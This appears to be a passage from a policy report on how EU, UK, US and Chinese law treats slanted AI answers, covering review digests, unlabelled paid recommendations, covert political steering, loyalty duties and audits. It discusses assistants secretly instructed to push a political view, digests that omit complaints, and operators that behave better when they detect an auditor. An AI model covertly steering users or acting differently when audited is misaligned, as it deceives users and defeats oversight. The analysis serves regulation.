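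The Directive also lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect on consumers. These include failing to disclose paid placement in search results and misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products. A review digest that reports only the positive points, as CarMax's and Newegg's do, could well count as misrepresentation if a shop published it in Europe.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is more explicit about digests. It bans traders from misleadingly publishing "consumer review information", meaning anything derived from reviews. One of its examples is publishing positive reviews while leaving out negative ones.

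The EU may soon replace its Directive with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 and that would apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the existing rules and adds new ones on manipulative design, personalisation and other online practices. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, but Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Digitalregeln*, by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), mentions a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

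Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices covered by consumer and data protection law. The proposal would close that gap, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The Commission could also add designs to a blacklist without new legislation, and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. A digest that puts praise above the reviews and hides the complaints behind a button might count as a manipulative interface, although the ban seems aimed more at layout than at the wording of an answer.

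The industry association CCIA objects that the proposal duplicates existing rules, as indicated by the title of its statement, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026). The law professor Christoph Busch disagrees, citing AI buying agents as an example of a gap the proposal would fill. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group EDRi but argues that it still leaves too much work to users. This seems a fair concern about any rule that relies on people reading a notice.

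### Platforms, search engines and automated decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Platforms must label advertisements and explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest ones must also offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Legislators wrote these rules with ranked feeds in mind, and it is less clear what the "main criteria" would be for an answer written by an AI.

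The DSA's rules on systemic risk are a better fit. Very large services, including Google Search and Amazon's store, must assess each year how they might harm elections, public health and consumer protection, among other things, and take steps to reduce those risks. Under these rules, an authority could ask how often AI Overviews misstate health advice without having to identify anyone who was harmed. However, the company first assesses its own risks, and the DSA sets no acceptable error rate. Standalone assistants are harder to classify. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes that EU digital rules only partly cover AI agents.

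Data protection law protects people when an AI system helps make decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The article still applies if a human merely signs off on the decision, because regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change it.

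In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA calculated and a bank used to decide whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI summary of a job application if managers nearly always follow it, although a summary usually leaves more to decide than a score does. Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that a separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR was still a proposal in late November 2026.

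### Britain's rules for Google's AI summaries

Britain has the most specific rules on AI search summaries. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on Google's conduct. The CMA issued its *Publisher CR Notice* on 3 June 2026, and the notice took effect on 3 December.

Google must now let publishers withhold their content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other AI services without penalising them in ordinary search results. From March 2027, publishers will also be able to withhold single pages. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. It must also explain how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI answers.

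The last duty requires Google to explain its method but not to reach any level of accuracy. The attribution duty is stronger. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 7% of the claims in AI Overviews did not appear in the cited pages, and the CMA could reasonably ask what Google is doing about that.

Publishers' right to withdraw could help or harm readers. It strengthens news organisations' position in negotiations with Google, and payment could help keep them in business as independent sources. But if the most careful publishers withdraw, the summaries will have to draw on less careful ones.

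Google must also give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in its AI features, including clicks. *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026) describes this as a duty to report clicks from AI Overviews for British users. Until now, researchers have had to recruit volunteers and install software to measure how often people open a source. The new figures will be less precise than they could be, because the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lets Google combine its AI features in them.

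A second requirement, from 17 June 2026, covers ranking. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside its AI features. That would make it harder for Google to favour a business partner's pages in an AI Overview, but it does not govern what the model writes about those pages.

### The United States

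No federal law deals specifically with manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. Unfairness is harder to establish because it requires substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

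The FTC has long treated disguised advertising as deceptive. In 2013 its staff told search companies to separate paid results clearly from other results, and to disclose advertising aloud when a voice assistant reads results to the user. In 2023 its staff wrote that people should know if an AI system's answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. This guidance is not binding, but it follows from the general rule. OpenAI has also promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that promise were false, it would itself be deceptive, which would give the FTC another possible ground for action.

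An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews. It also bars a business that hides negative reviews from implying that it displays all or most of the reviews it received. The rule concerns the reviews themselves, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI summary that leaves out complaints that the site still displays.

Some of the FTC's earlier actions on AI dealt with other problems. In 2025 it ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 over unsupported claims about what the product could do. Later that year it demanded information from seven companies on how companion chatbots affect children.

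Most state laws on chatbots are narrow. Since 2019, California has banned bots from misleading people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. An assistant that everyone knows is an AI can therefore argue for a candidate under secret instructions without breaking that law. Texas bans AI systems intentionally designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so the ban covers almost no commercial steering.

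Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to dealing with paid recommendations. A chatbot may not promote a product in conversation unless it identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company also may not target advertisements using what people tell the chatbot. If this rule covered all assistants, it would ban much of the personalised advertising now appearing in them.

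The federal government has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require changes to truthful AI outputs. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may deter a small state from passing such laws.

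### China's rules on human-like AI

China has restricted recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies may not use them to manipulate search rankings or lists of trending topics, and users can switch off personalised recommendations.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, and invited comments until 25 January 2026. The draft would ban providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers would have to watch for signs of harmful use and hand some conversations to a human when a user seems at risk of self-harm.

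The draft's ban on manipulation is broader than the EU's because it does not require significant harm, but the draft does not establish what providers must do today. The measures would not cover a review digest, since it has no personality. The draft also requires training data to reflect "core socialist values", so a state can restrict manipulation by companies while requiring a slant of its own.

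### Three test cases

Suppose an assistant's answers are slanted in one of three ways. The developer's training may cause it to leave several complaints about a camera's shutter out of a digest. It may recommend the camera because the manufacturer paid, with no label disclosing the payment. Or the operator may secretly instruct it to argue against universal basic income.

| Rule | Accidental slant | Unlabelled paid recommendation | Covert political steering |
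|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | Only if significant harm is likely | Possible, but very hard to prove |
| EU consumer law | Yes, if it misleads shoppers | Yes | Only if the operator sold the assistant as neutral |
| EU Digital Services Act | A risk for the largest services to assess | Platforms must label advertisements | A risk for the largest services to assess |
| US FTC Act | Yes, if it misleads shoppers | Yes | Only if the operator promised neutrality |

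The law covers the paid recommendation best. European and American authorities can act on the missing disclosure alone, without having to show that the camera was bad. Their main difficulty is detecting the payment, because one that shaped a model's training would not appear as a sponsored line in any particular answer.

The law only partly covers accidental slant. If the slant concerns a product, a regulator can treat the digest as misleading whatever the shop intended. If it concerns health or news, consumer law mostly does not apply, because the operator is not selling the thing it describes. Other law may offer little protection, as an Austrian case shows. A newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction and sued. In 2021 the Court of Justice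 held that a newspaper containing bad health advice is not a defective product. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but their preamble still excludes information as such. An AI summary that turned minutes into hours could plausibly count as either faulty software or mere information.

The law protects people least against covert political steering. Article 5 of the AI Act requires an authority to show that someone made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and hidden arguments had too little effect in the eight-week field experiment for its results to show this. From December 2027 the Act will treat systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which imposes duties such as documentation and oversight but does not ban them.

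The EU's rules on political advertising may be more useful. Since October 2025, they have required messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation to carry a label identifying the sponsor, and they can cover messages that an organisation produces in-house. An operator that steers users on a pending bill might therefore have to disclose the steering. The rules would not cover steering on a subject with no bill or vote attached.

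In the United States, the First Amendment strongly protects companies' political speech. One federal policy describes covert steering almost exactly, but it applies only to models the government buys. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to avoid language models whose developers intentionally built in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

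### Should assistants owe their users loyalty?

Doctors and lawyers know far more than the people they advise, so the law makes them put those people's interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies are in a similar position and should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These companies could still earn money from advertising, but could not invite people's trust and then use it against them. An assistant with such a duty could not leave out the shutter to raise sales, even if its operator disclosed the commission somewhere.

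The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains a limited version of this idea for AI agents that can buy things. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, some purchases or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty and points out that it favors agents whose users pay for them, which could act without interruption.

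The rule imposes a duty to disclose, which is weaker than a duty of loyalty. Someone who loyally represented a shopper would not recommend a worse camera for a commission. Most people in the book experiment followed the persuasive chatbot despite a warning and labels, so many shoppers might confirm the purchase even after a disclosure. The rule also covers only software that can conclude contracts. If the assistant recommends a camera and the shopper places the order, the older rules on hidden advertising apply.

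Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known criticism of Balkin's idea in 2019. They argue that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company funded by advertising earns more when users do things that may not be good for them. A vague duty of loyalty might leave that business model in place while making it look respectable. Balkin replies that the law can limit what companies do for shareholders, as it does with pollution. He is right in principle, but courts would need to know what loyalty requires in a 300-character digest.

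It is also unclear whom an AI system should be loyal to. A shopper's own assistant should obviously be loyal to the shopper, but a shop's digest serves the shop, its sellers and thousands of customers who want different things. Few people expect a salesperson to represent their interests as a lawyer would. A duty of loyalty therefore seems better suited to personal assistants, especially those that people consult about money, health or relationships.

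Constitutional protection of free speech is a further obstacle in the United States. Balkin relied partly on the idea that the state has more freedom to regulate what professionals tell their clients, but in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. Requirements to disclose plain facts, such as a payment, are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, which may be why legislators keep proposing them.

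An assistant loyal to the shopper also needs access to shops. A US appeals court made this easier in 2026, when it lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Legal 500, the court reasoned that, on the evidence before it, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

### Outside audits

Few of these rules help if nobody can detect the slant, so several proposals would let outsiders inspect the systems. The DSA already requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an annual independent audit, and it lets vetted researchers request data from them to study systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful AI models, which companies can sign voluntarily, lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers should assess, generally with help from outside evaluators.

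An auditor could examine an intermediary's answers or its instructions. Detecting a hidden aim from answers alone can take many conversations. In the field experiment, the assistant with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If a normal assistant did so in 1%, an auditor would need about 580 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would also have to suspect that the hidden aim involved basic income, and have a normal version for comparison.

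An auditor who read the instructions would have found the aim in minutes. A slant that came from training would not appear there, so auditors would still have to test answers, for instance by comparing them with a digest written only to help shoppers. An operator might behave better when it recognises an auditor, just as Volkswagen's cars emitted less when they detected an emissions test, so auditors would also need samples of the answers real users received. Those samples would raise privacy problems, because people tell assistants a great deal about themselves.

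Small companies can reasonably object to the cost of audits, but large ones have less reason to. Xu and colleagues used an AI model for most of their audit of Google's overviews, so checking whether sources support an answer need not take much labour. Checking for omissions takes more human judgement and therefore costs more. Legislators could limit audits to intermediaries above a certain number of users, as the DSA does.

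American courts may object to some forms of audit. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A law that required an operator to publish an opinion on its own political bias could be blocked for the same reason. A duty to keep past instructions and give them to a regulator investigating a specific complaint would be easier to defend.

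Proof of harm is the hardest objection to answer, because small shifts across millions of people can matter in total without being measurable in any one person. Legislators can avoid the problem by regulating conduct. A ban on unlabelled advertising does not require proof that the advertisement worked, and neither would a ban on secret instructions to favour a sponsor or a political cause. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) recommends a broader rule for EU consumer law, which would treat the exploitation of "digital asymmetry", the advantage that companies have over their users online, as a breach of a trader's professional duties. That rule could cover the shop that tests twenty digests and keeps whichever sells most. But since every large online shop tests its pages, courts would have to decide when ordinary testing becomes exploitation.
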